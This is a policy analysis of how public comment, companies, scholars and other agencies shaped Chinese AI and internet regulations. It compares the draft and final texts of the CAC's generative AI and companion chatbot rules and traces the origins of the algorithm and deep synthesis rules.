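Comments from people with strong views can still be useful to a regulator. The CAC's 2022 measures on data exports required security assessments that its own local offices could not keep up with, and they approved only a handful of exports in the first year or two. In 2024 the CAC reversed many of the restrictions in new provisions. Brussee thinks the CAC might have avoided the reversal if it had taken companies' objections more seriously.

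### The generative AI rules, clause by clause

By Brussee's measures, the generative AI rules rank second among CAC documents both in how heavily they were amended and in how many agencies issued them. Ten specialists discussed the draft in April 2023 in DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, and according to Brussee, none of them explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a sharp turn from a draft that strongly emphasized control to a text that gave more weight to innovation.

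*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) is an English translation of the draft, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces an English translation of the final text. Cai Peng's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, prepared at the law firm Zhong Lun, sets the two Chinese versions side by side.

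| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Services to the public in mainland China, with an express exemption for research and in-house use |
| Responsibility for outputs | Provider responsible as producer of the generated content | Provider responsible as a producer of online content |
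| Unacceptable outputs | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months to stop them recurring | Stop and remove illegal content promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Accuracy of outputs | Must be "true and accurate" | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Effective measures to improve these qualities |
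| Security assessment | All services offered to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension |
| Core socialist values | Generated content must reflect them | Providers and users must uphold them |
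| Issuing agencies | CAC alone | CAC and six others |

Brussee and other analysts regard the exemption for research and in-house use as the most important change. The final rules do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so an AI system that helps run a factory is exempt. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, credit public comments with this exemption in their note *平衡与发展* and say that it relieved both developers and businesses that wanted to use AI internally.

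The exemption for developers that do not serve the public may have been partly a clarification. The common English translation of the draft suggests that it covered all research and development. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argue that this translation is misleading and that the Chinese sentence already made service to the public a condition. If they are right, the draft also excluded laboratories that never released a product. But the draft did not define "the public", so a company that licensed a chatbot for its own staff could not have been sure whether the rules applied to it. The exemption does less for developers who plan to release their models, because the final text still regulates how providers of services to the public train them.

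**Responsibility for outputs.** The draft applied the CAC's usual rule for online content, which holds whoever produces or hosts content responsible for it. Regulators would therefore judge a company by what its chatbot produced, however hard the company had tried to prevent mistakes. Because the draft also required all content to be true, this was close to unworkable. For example, whether a picture of a dragon is accurate depends on whether a user presents it as zoology or folklore, which the company can't know in advance.

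The final text still holds the provider responsible as a content producer. Brussee describes this liability as softened, which is accurate for the duties attached to it, most of which now require effective measures. The final text also drops the three-month deadline for retraining. But the provider must now act promptly when it discovers illegal content, and must report it to the authorities, which the draft had not required. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, add that the new wording comes from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, which define a producer as someone who creates or publishes material. That definition fits a chatbot provider awkwardly, because the chatbot generates each answer in response to a user's prompt.

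The clauses on accuracy changed most clearly in the companies' favour. Language models learn from vast amounts of internet text, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true and objective. Under the final text, companies should improve the quality of their data and the reliability of their answers. The draft prohibited all false information, which on a strict reading would have included fiction, while the final text prohibits "fake and harmful" information.

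Removing the draft's fines was a small concession. The maximum fine was 100,000 yuan, then about 15,000 US dollars, which would have meant little to a large technology company. Both the draft and the final rules first apply the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and personal information laws, and both provide for criminal prosecution. Regulators also lost the power to order a service's termination, which probably mattered more, although they can still suspend a service.

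The clause on core socialist values stayed, and parts of it became stricter. The final text dropped the draft's ban on content that might disturb economic or social order, but it added bans on content that endangers national security and interests, harms the country's image or undermines social stability. It also describes the listed content as prohibited by laws and administrative regulations, which may give companies something firmer to check against. Sun and Zeng note that the clause now covers users of AI services as well as the companies that provide them.

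The results for ordinary users were mixed. The final text omits the draft's ban on building profiles of users from what they typed. The draft also required companies to protect all users from addiction and excessive reliance, but the final text requires this only for minors. The general clause against discrimination now covers health and still covers ethnicity, but the Chinese text no longer mentions race. However, companies must now give people an easy way to complain, publish time limits for answering, and tell them the outcome. They must not collect unnecessary personal information.

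The final rules also dropped the draft's requirement that users give their real identity. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, took this to mean that people could now use chatbots anonymously. This is doubtful because the draft based the requirement on the Cybersecurity Law, and removing the reference did not repeal that law.

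After public comment, regulators eased the duties companies found hardest to meet, but they kept the rules' political content and in places expanded it. This is consistent with commenters being able to influence how a rule works but not its purpose. The practical changes were still substantial.

### What the critics had asked for

Much of the criticism was public. The Chinese scholars who sent the CAC their critical articles wanted a softer approach that would protect technological development. According to Sun and Zeng, seven of them proposed that the CAC stop treating every generative AI service as capable of swaying public opinion, and require a security assessment only from those that were. The final text limits the requirement to those services.

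It is less clear how much the change achieved, since a popular chatbot can plausibly influence opinion. Eleven companies had reportedly completed the filing and received approval by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect. Some may have filed voluntarily, to be safe.

Companies and lawyers focused on the data clauses. They doubted that anyone could verify material from the open internet or synthetic data generated by other models. Sun and Zeng raised a related problem with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Developers often release these models without fully disclosing the training data, and others build on them in long chains. A small business at the end of a chain could hardly describe data it had never seen or vouch for its accuracy.

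The day before comments closed, even the state-run China Daily (2023) reported that the AI industry was likely to bear "heavy transaction and social costs" under the draft. The government probably would not have let its own newspaper print this if it had wanted only praise.

Sun and Zeng think that input from industry and legal experts shaped several of the revisions. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii, CloudWalk and research institutes affiliated with the industry ministry. Their evidence is that the final text matches what these organisations had said, but this cannot show how the objections reached the CAC.

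### Why the CAC gave way

The order that issued the rules is a small clue to what happened in the 64 days between the close of comments and publication. According to the order, the CAC's leadership meeting approved the text on 23 May, only 13 days after the deadline, and the heads of all seven agencies signed 48 days later.

The CAC's drafters may have read comments as they arrived and made most of the changes quickly. Or the CAC may have approved something closer to its original draft, which the other agencies forced it to loosen in the following weeks. The 23 May version would show which happened, but the CAC has not published it.

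Some of the new provisions look like the work of other ministries. The draft had one short article supporting innovation, while the final text promotes computing infrastructure, the sharing of computing resources, public collections of training data, and home-grown chips. The CAC's requirements would have been workable without these additions, which resemble the normal business of the planning agency and the ministries for industry and for science, all of which signed the final rules. Sun and Zeng conclude that the CAC plays a less prominent role in the final rules than in the draft. Jia and Wang point out that the draft cited laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information as its legal basis, and the final text added the law on scientific and technological progress.

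Competition with the United States gave advocates of looser rules a strong argument. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, an analysis from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, notes that the American export controls of October 2022 made it harder for Chinese companies to buy the advanced chips they needed to train models. Chinese AI companies were already struggling, in an industry the government considered strategically vital. The analysis suggests that companies could have presented slow development as a security risk, since China might fall behind its main rival. This argument would have appealed to the CAC, which cares chiefly about security. The CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes had caused less conflict because much less was at stake for China's development.

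Xi Jinping may also have influenced the changes. An official explanation of the rules, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists an instruction from Xi as the first reason for them. On 28 April 2023, while the comment period was still open, he told a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that China should take the development of general AI seriously, create an environment for innovation, and guard against risks. Chinese officials routinely credit Xi's instructions, so the reference proves little by itself. The instruction is also vague enough to support either a strict or a lenient rule, but any ministry that wanted to loosen the draft could now cite it.

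The government was also repairing relations with its technology companies after a long crackdown. Premier Li Qiang met leading internet firms on 12 July, the day before the rules came out. The meeting is evidence of a general shift in economic policy that would have favoured looser rules anyway, but it cannot have caused the changes, because the agencies had signed the rules two days before it took place.

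These explanations are compatible. The companies and scholars could explain why the draft would not work, the economic ministries had a reason to support them, and rivalry with the United States made it harder for the CAC to refuse. Brussee similarly argues that consultation exposes conflicts between security and development and helps officials adjust the balance without changing their basic priorities. On this account, the CAC accepts outside input when it serves the agency's own goals.

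None of these explanations includes a comment from an ordinary user that changed a clause. There may have been some, but the CAC weakened the clauses on profiling and addiction, both of which protected users.

### Local policies with and without comment

Gueorguiev tried to find out what would have happened to local policies without public comment, which a single rule cannot show. Before 2018, local officials in China largely chose which drafts to publish for comment, so similar policies went through comment in some provinces and not in others. For example, many provinces passed their own versions of the national labour contract law, but only some asked the public first.

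If comments help officials catch mistakes, the resulting policies should last longer. To test this, Gueorguiev combined a legal archive at Peking University with records of online consultations, and compared local regulations and laws on the same subject adopted between 2007 and early 2013. Local governments issue the regulations, and local people's congresses pass the laws.

Local authorities repealed 151 policies that they had drafted without online comment, but none of the 611 that they had opened to comment. If they had repealed the second group at the same rate as the first, they would have repealed about 19 of the 611.

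But online consultation was spreading during these years, and in the subject areas Gueorguiev compared, the policies that went through it were on average more than a year newer than the others. They had less time to go wrong before the data ended in April 2013, and it's hard to tell how much of the difference this explains.

Gueorguiev's other comparisons allow for age and show much more modest effects. Regulations that had gone through comment needed about six fewer amendments per hundred, though this estimate passes only a loose test of statistical significance. They also lasted about 45 days longer before being amended or repealed, compared with a typical lifespan of around 950 days. (*Yellow on Red*, Gueorguiev's earlier summary of the research, gave slightly larger figures of 7 percent and 47 days.) The effects on local laws were smaller and less certain. Gueorguiev had predicted this,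 because a law already faces some scrutiny in the local congress, while a government can issue a regulation on its own.

Public comment also seems to slow adoption. Provinces that consulted the public on a regulation adopted it about 122 days later than provinces that did not, a gap much longer than a normal comment period. Officials may have spent the extra time on revisions, but Gueorguiev measured only when each province adopted its version, not when it started work.

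Gueorguiev compares policies on the same subject, which partly answers the objection that officials might consult only on easy subjects. Officials in Hunan, Sichuan and Guangdong also said they published drafts when the public had a direct interest and when they expected useful comments. None of them mentioned fear of criticism. More than 30 percent of the drafts that went out for comment never became policy, which suggests that the outcome was often still open. A harder objection to answer is that an office that consults may also draft more carefully in other ways.

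Researchers could not easily make the same comparison for the CAC's recent rules, because hardly any of them went without comment.

Longer-lasting policies fit the information view better than the display view, since consultation held only for display should not improve a regulation. But Gueorguiev did not compare drafts with final texts across the sample, so the figures can't show that officials adopted what people asked for. A regulation may also last because it suits the government, whatever the public thinks of it.

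Gueorguiev describes one national law that included some of what public commenters had demanded. The legislature released a draft amendment to the Environmental Protection Law in August 2012, revised it over several rounds of comment, and adopted it in April 2014. Commenters had demanded heavier fines for polluters and a right for environmental organisations to sue them. The final law contained both, with fines that grew each day until the pollution stopped. It did not include a right to sue government agencies that failed to enforce the rules, which many commenters had also wanted.

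## Whose concerns entered the algorithm, deepfake and companion chatbot rules

Comparing a draft with its final text can't show the origin of a concern that was already in the draft. For the algorithm and deep synthesis rules, Sheehan traces terms and requirements back to before the drafts. The companion chatbot rules are more recent, but their draft and final versions are both public, and the largest companies have already reacted to them.

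### News apps without an editor

Toutiao ("Headlines") is an app that uses software to pick news for each reader. ByteDance, which later made TikTok, created it in 2012, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app's only job was to match people with whatever interested them, vulgar or not. He did not think the company should instil values in its users, and he rejected the suggestion that it needed an editor-in-chief.

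The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, responded that same month with an editorial that did not name the app but called for editors-in-chief who could "guard, guide, and lead" in an age of algorithms. In September 2017, the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in an "information cocoon" and infringing copyright. In the last article, it asked the government for better regulation.

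The CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, and two days later the app replaced its default social news channel with one that promoted the Party's line. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app for sharing jokes. Zhang apologised and promised to bring the algorithms closer to national values.

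Readers might have made some of these complaints too. State television had caught Toutiao showing dubious medical advertisements. These had been a sensitive subject since 2016, when a student died after treatment found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. An employee of a different news app told Sheehan that the team put more sexual content into people's feeds whenever user numbers fell. But Sheehan thinks the crackdown was mainly meant to control which stories people see. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let software choose stories based on each reader's interests.

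It is therefore hard to say that the algorithm rules took up readers' concerns. Readers had made Toutiao popular, and the rules were partly meant to stop apps from just giving readers what they picked. Companies must manually intervene in lists of top searches and hot topics to make them fit "mainstream value orientations". But clicks are a poor guide to what people value, and many readers may have disliked their own feeds. The rules also let users turn off recommendations, delete the tags an app uses to personalise their feed, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major impact on their rights.

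Companies and technical experts were involved long before the public. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The committee held workshops with academics, think tanks and leading platforms, and drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data and respect their right to choose. The public first saw a draft rule in August 2021. According to Sheehan, the CAC may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation and sometimes asks them to draft parts of it.

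The CAC alone issued the draft, but the market regulator co-signed the final version, which added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. Sheehan attributes the ban to the market regulator. That agency enforces competition law and was then campaigning against the big platforms, so it most likely asked for the clause.

### The delivery riders

The protection for workers was unrelated to news feeds and wasn't an obvious interest of any agency that signed the rules. By 2020 about six million people in China delivered food for a living, mostly for Meituan and Ele.me, which together had 98 percent of the market. Software assigned orders, chose routes, set delivery times and calculated pay. Competition between the two companies kept pushing delivery times and pay down.

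In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation titled "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid being late. One rider, Wei Lai, recalled that he saw a bus kill another rider at a junction but didn't stop because his own order was late. The article relied heavily on sociologists who had spent years surveying riders. *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publishing house but has a reputation for risky journalism.

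The article went viral, and readers attacked the companies. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers offer to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible delivery time, which many commentators dismissed as passing the problem on to customers. On 7 July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told delivery companies to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate algorithm" when setting delivery times.

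Article 20 of the algorithm rules made this binding. It requires companies that use algorithms to dispatch work to protect workers' legal rights, including pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay and schedules. Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry led to this clause.

Sheehan's account is inconsistent on when the clause appeared. He lists it among the additions made between the draft and the final version, but also writes that the August 2021 draft already contained it. The earlier date seems more likely, since the government had asked for much the same thing in July. If so, the clause did not result from the comment period, and Brussee's terms would class it as responsiveness rather than consultation.

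The riders had almost no channel of their own for influencing the rules. They could email the CAC about the draft like anyone else. They had been striking more often in the years before the article, but the police often detained the leaders. In January 2021 an Ele.me driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser. Sheehan sees a familiar pattern in which the government arrests people who organise without permission but also tries to fix what made them angry.

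Riders influenced the rule indirectly, through the sociologists who surveyed them and the journalists who wrote about them. This affected which grievances the rule addressed. A regulator could ask a company to adjust delivery times and pay. But Article 20 did not give riders a way to bargain over the algorithm, and many still lacked proper contracts.

Even so, this case is probably the best evidence for the official view that the Party gathers the people's concerns. The clause cost two powerful companies money and had little to do with the CAC's usual work of controlling content. But the State Council had taken up the riders' cause before the draft came out, so the CAC was not the only part of government listening to them. The CAC also had its own reason to care, since it monitors online anger as part of its job as censor.

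The clause had some effect. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its public filing that it now calculates four delivery-time estimates and uses the longest. It is doubtful that riders' lives improved much, as anecdotal reports still describe exhausting and insecure work.

### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

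In February 2019 an internet user known as Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had swapped one actress's face for another's. It spread immediately, and people argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of the technology. He took the clip down within two days and apologised. By April, after "some ministries" had raised the problem, legislators had added a ban on such forgeries to a draft section of the civil code.

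In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and critics worried about privacy and misinformation. The CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video soon afterwards. An official explaining the rules in the CAC's *就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019) warned that people could use deepfakes to infringe others' rights, but also to endanger national security and disrupt social order.

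Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and has film, streaming and games businesses, had good reason to worry about deepfake regulation. In May 2020 its in-house think tank published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for all AI-generated media and stigmatised a useful technology. The think tank proposed the term "deep synthesis" instead and described uses in entertainment, education and health care. It acknowledged the dangers of fraud and misinformation but advised governments not to rush into regulation.

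Sheehan found that "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee still used "deepfakes" when it listed subjects for future legislation. But the CAC's January 2022 draft, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), used Tencent's term in its title.

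The name changed before the comment period opened, so the public had no part in the change. How it happened is unknown. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed the CAC to adopt the new term, or officials may have picked it up from policy discussions. Officials could also have accepted the term on its merits, since it was more accurate for most AI-generated media.

The resulting rule may have been broader than Tencent wanted. Regulators had been concerned mainly with forged faces, but the CAC adopted the wider definition along with the milder name, so the rules cover AI that generates or edits text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Sheehan suggests the report may have helped make the rule broader but somewhat less severe, though he adds that officials may have planned a broad rule anyway. Because the definition includes text, the rules already applied to chatbots when they took effect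 in January 2023, three months before the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI.

The rules address the public's original worry about stolen faces, but fairly weakly. A company that offers face or voice editing must remind users to get consent from the person they are editing, so that person depends on the user to ask. Companies must also assess the security of tools that could produce content affecting national security or "the nation's image", which was the officials' concern. People who made face-swap videos for fun had hardly any say, and the best known of them had mainly apologised.

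Some of the ideas in this debate came from abroad. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and one newspaper cited a video explainer from the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan's employer. Foreign researchers probably found it easier than Chinese users did to get their ideas into the discussion.

### Where the companion chatbot rules came from

Chinese officials had several reasons to worry about chatbots that act as friends or lovers. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, point to China's long campaign against children's addiction to video games and the internet. Chinese policy discussions also frequently cited an American lawsuit in which a Florida mother alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged her teenager's suicidal thoughts. In September 2025 an influential Chinese standards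 body listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk.

Singer and Sheehan knew of no equally well-publicised case in China. In CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons do mention a Chinese teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under its influence. But an American family's influence on the Chinese rules is easier to trace than any Chinese user's.

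The government also wanted the industry to grow. In December 2025, the CAC published its draft with a commentary by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Li cited the State Council's plan to speed up development of companion AI and build a "warmer" society, and listed the dangers of leaked secrets, emotional dependence and harm to children.

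Geopolitechs published an English translation of the draft and reported heated discussion of it among people who work on AI in China. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated the final text as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), so the two versions can be compared in full.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users | Only services with continuing emotional interaction; exemption for customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools without it |
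| Training on chats | Separate consent for all chats and for sensitive personal information | Separate consent only for chats that count as sensitive personal information |
| User threatens suicide or self-harm | Human operator takes over; company contacts guardian or emergency contact | Company intervenes, for example by providing help, and contacts guardian or emergency contact |
| Simulated relatives | Ban for elderly users | Ban for minors; no ban for elderly users |
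| Simulated partners for minors | Guardian's consent, as for all emotional companionship | Ban |
| Other human-like services for minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Guardian's consent for children under 14 |
| Past chats | Users may delete them; guardians may ask for deletion of a minor's | Users may copy or delete them; no separate right for guardians |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 where a violation harms someone's life or health |
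| Issuing agencies | CAC alone | CAC and four others |

### What changed and who had asked for it

Lawyers worried about the draft's scope from the start. Jia and Long (2026), of the firm Han Kun, noted that "emotional interaction" might need further clarification. Singer and Sheehan thought nearly any public chatbot could fit the definition, since most can simulate a personality and will discuss feelings if a user wants to.

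Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, suggested defining the behaviour instead of the product. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the AI actively recognises the user's emotions, this recognition affects its answers, and it responds in a structured, empathetic style.

The CAC chose a simpler solution, limiting the rules to "continuing" emotional interaction and exempting a list of everyday tools that do not involve it. This helped makers of ordinary assistants but did not fully settle the matter. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) call for more precise regulation of these services and say the key concepts still need better definition.

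The consent clause allows a rare test of a prediction about a Chinese rule. Existing Chinese standards let companies train their models on users' chats by default, as long as users can opt out. The draft would have made companies ask users first. Geopolitechs predicted that this would make such data almost impossible to obtain. In late February 2026, a month after comments closed, Singer and Sheehan called the clause "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely".

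Six weeks later, the CAC published a final text that softened the clause. Companies now need separate consent only to train on chats that count as sensitive personal information. The prediction was correct but not especially risky, because it allowed for two outcomes and the clause was clearly expensive. It is still informative that Singer and Sheehan could make it by knowing which requirement would hurt companies most and how much the government cared about competing in AI, without knowing what any member of the public had written to the CAC.

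How much the companies gained depends on how regulators interpret the new clause. Duan, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), also lawyers at Han Kun, still advise in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that using data to train human-like services requires separate consent, and that the industry may have to change its opt-out practice. Because people tell companion chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, a company would have to separate sensitive chats from the rest or ask every user for consent.

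The change was a loss for users, because the draft would have required companies to get their consent before training on the emotional data they shared. Xin Yanyan, who studies AI governance at Fudan University, argues in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that people who confide in these services are supplying technology companies with this data for free. Xinhua (2026) reported on the day the rules took effect that they "give users full control over their personal data", which is hard to reconcile with the final clause.

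The CAC replaced the requirement for a human to take over a conversation about suicide with a general duty to intervene, and it is harder to tell whose concerns led to this change. The requirement would have been expensive, since a large service would need trained staff around the clock. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, describes it as one of several requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Singer and Sheehan also cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger who suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. Both the companies' interest and Daum's concern for users favoured dropping the requirement, so the change is not evidence of which one mattered to the CAC.

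The draft's ban on simulating elderly users' relatives would have protected these users from being deceived or exploited through a familiar voice, but it would also have stopped a widow from talking to a simulation of her husband even if she wanted to. The final text only requires companies to guide elderly users, warn them about risks and respond when they ask for help. It also encourages companies to expand companionship services for the elderly, which suits both the government's plans for the industry and the companies that sell them. Older people may have welcomed the change, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked them. The CAC addressed permission to simulate a dead person separately, in a draft on digital humans that was open for comment until 6 May 2026.

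The CAC made protections for children stricter in most respects. It banned services from offering any minor a virtual partner or relative, which the draft would have allowed with a guardian's consent. It also prohibited content that might lead minors to copy dangerous behaviour or pick up bad habits. But it removed guardians' right to request the deletion of a minor's chats. Geopolitechs had criticised this right, citing the example of a 16-year-old whose parents erase years of conversations with a virtual companion that was the teenager's only confidant.

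Companies did not get everything they might have wanted. The final text includes fines, which the CAC had removed from the generative AI rules. The list of forbidden political content also grew, and now includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, "historical nihilism" (the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its history) and anything contrary to core socialist values. The draft had also called for training data to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Geopolitechs had doubted that anyone could turn this into a practical test, and the CAC dropped it.

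### The end of user-built companions

Doubao and Qwen, the chatbots of ByteDance and Alibaba, are the two most popular AI apps in China, with roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Both let users create their own characters to talk to. In early July the two companies announced that they would remove this feature around 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Tencent had removed it from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. Caixin's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) attributes the removals at Alibaba and ByteDance to the rules.

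Users had about ten days' notice. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* describes how they reacted on the social platform Rednote. Some mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners and trained for years to speak like them. Others were angry about losing a character they saw as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents whose small children used AI companions a lot were relieved. The article gives no figures for each reaction, and people who post about a loss are probably not typical users.

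ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. When a *Beijing Daily* journalist turned on Maoxiang's mode for minors, only four characters remained: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper. Many smaller companion apps kept running, so some users may have moved to services with weaker safeguards.

Someone who read the draft in January could hardly have foreseen any of this. The draft did not ban characters that adult users create for themselves. Its ban on simulated relatives gave a warning to elderly people talking to a simulated husband or wife, but they had reason to feel safe again once the CAC dropped that ban in April. A 30-year-old in the same position had no such warning. The draft provided for measures such as advance notice when a company withdrew a feature. The final text required notice where possible,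 but neither version set a minimum period.

The final text does not ban these characters for adults either. The companies removed them, and the revisions may have given them more reason to do so. The draft's scope was so broad that a general assistant like Doubao risked falling under the rules whether or not it hosted companions, so ByteDance would have gained little by removing them. The final text exempts everyday tools without continuing emotional interaction, so ByteDance and Alibaba could remove the characters and argue that their main products were now exempt. This is an inference from the two texts, but it fits the companies' decision to remove the companions and leave the rest of the assistant alone. If it is right, the narrower scope that relieved the industry also led to these users losing their companions.

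Two other changes gave companies more reason to be cautious. The final text adds the fines and prohibits services from "excessively catering to users" in ways that make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. The draft had already told companies not to make dependence a design objective, but a company can more easily deny intending dependence than causing it. Just Security points out that the line is hard to draw, since "one person's harmless comfort is another's dependency".

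A user who wanted to object in January would have had to guess how the CAC would revise the text and how the largest companies would then respond. Unlike compliance lawyers, most people with an AI girlfriend don't make such predictions for a living, and they may also be reluctant to explain the relationship to a regulator by email. The draft had only let users delete their chats. The final text also gave them a right to copy them, which was one improvement for those who lost a companion, although a transcript is a poor substitute for someone to talk to.

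The rules also reflect a view of how people ought to live. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, which compares the Chinese draft with the laws of New York and California, Xin (2026) finds that the American laws let users decide how close to be to a chatbot and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and places their relationship with a chatbot within a wider network of social ties and values. Many Chinese parents presumably agree with this approach. But one forecast put people aged 18 to 24 at about 65 percent of the Chinese market for AI companions. As adults, they are not covered by the special protections for minors, and those who wanted to keep their companions had no organisation to represent them. Xin supports the rules but considers the balance between users' autonomy and their protection an open problem.

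### Scholars' draft laws

Legal scholars can also influence AI rules by publishing their own draft laws. Three groups have produced unofficial drafts of the general AI law that China still lacks. The first came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in August 2023 and is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A group at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote another, and scholars at Nanjing University published the third on 9 April 2026, the day before the companion chatbot rules came out.

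Scholars who write a complete draft can do more than those who comment on one, because they choose its subject and structure. According to AI Safety China, the Nanjing scholars wrote 13 pages of general principles, where the other groups had written about 30 pages of more detailed law. Their lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the government's own use of AI.

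The Nanjing draft goes well beyond the CAC's rules. It would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors, give rights to people affected by AI systems, and, in four articles, constrain how the state uses AI. A citizen emailing the CAC about companion chatbots could not have put the state's use of AI on the agenda.

There is little evidence so far that these drafts have changed official policy. Also in April 2026, state media published two articles against a unified law, one arguing that conditions were "not ripe". The scholars do not represent the public either, though they may sometimes speak up for people who lack a channel, as the sociologists did for delivery riders. Their influence depends on officials choosing to borrow from their work, and an official can adopt the Nanjing draft's classification of high-risk systems without its limits on the state.

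## Who comments and who is answered, in China and in democracies

Unlike the CAC, some Chinese ministries and local governments publish the comments they receive, and political scientists have used these to find out who writes in and who gets a reply. Because these bodies are more open than the CAC, the comments they publish probably show public comment in China at its best.

### How many Chinese agencies open their drafts

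Balla and Xie checked the websites of 24 central ministries and 31 provincial-level governments in 2014 and again in 2021. The share that published drafts for comment rose from 65 to 87 percent, and the average number of consultations per body rose from about 0.8 a month to two. They had reasons to think that consultation might fade instead, since ambitious Chinese officials prefer launching their own reforms to continuing a predecessor's, and the political system became more authoritarian under Xi Jinping in those years.

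Two ministries, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Ethnic Affairs Commission, consulted the public in 2014 but no longer did so in 2021. Both work on subjects the Party considers sensitive. The audits did not cover the CAC, which isn't a cabinet department. The CAC is unusual because it also handles a sensitive subject but consults on nearly every regulation.

Of the bodies that consulted the public, only 19 percent disclosed anything about the content of the comments in 2014, and 40 percent did in 2021. Among the bodies that consulted in both years, the whole increase came from the provinces. Only three ministries disclosed this information in each year.

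### Who writes in

Balla and Xie, in an earlier comparison with the United States, studied two of China's most open government bodies, the Ministry of Commerce and the city government of Guangzhou. Most of their consultations drew fewer than ten comments, and nearly 90 percent drew fewer than fifty. The exceptions were about everyday life. When Guangzhou proposed requiring primary schools to run after-school programmes, it received 4,807 comments, with parents strongly in favour and teachers firmly against.

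In Guangzhou most commenters were citizens. At the Ministry of Commerce, which lets people state their affiliation, local governments sent the most comments, followed by private companies, individuals, non-profit organisations and universities. The largest source of comments there was therefore part of the state, which fits the bargaining view, since a local government can use a comment period to argue with a ministry above it.

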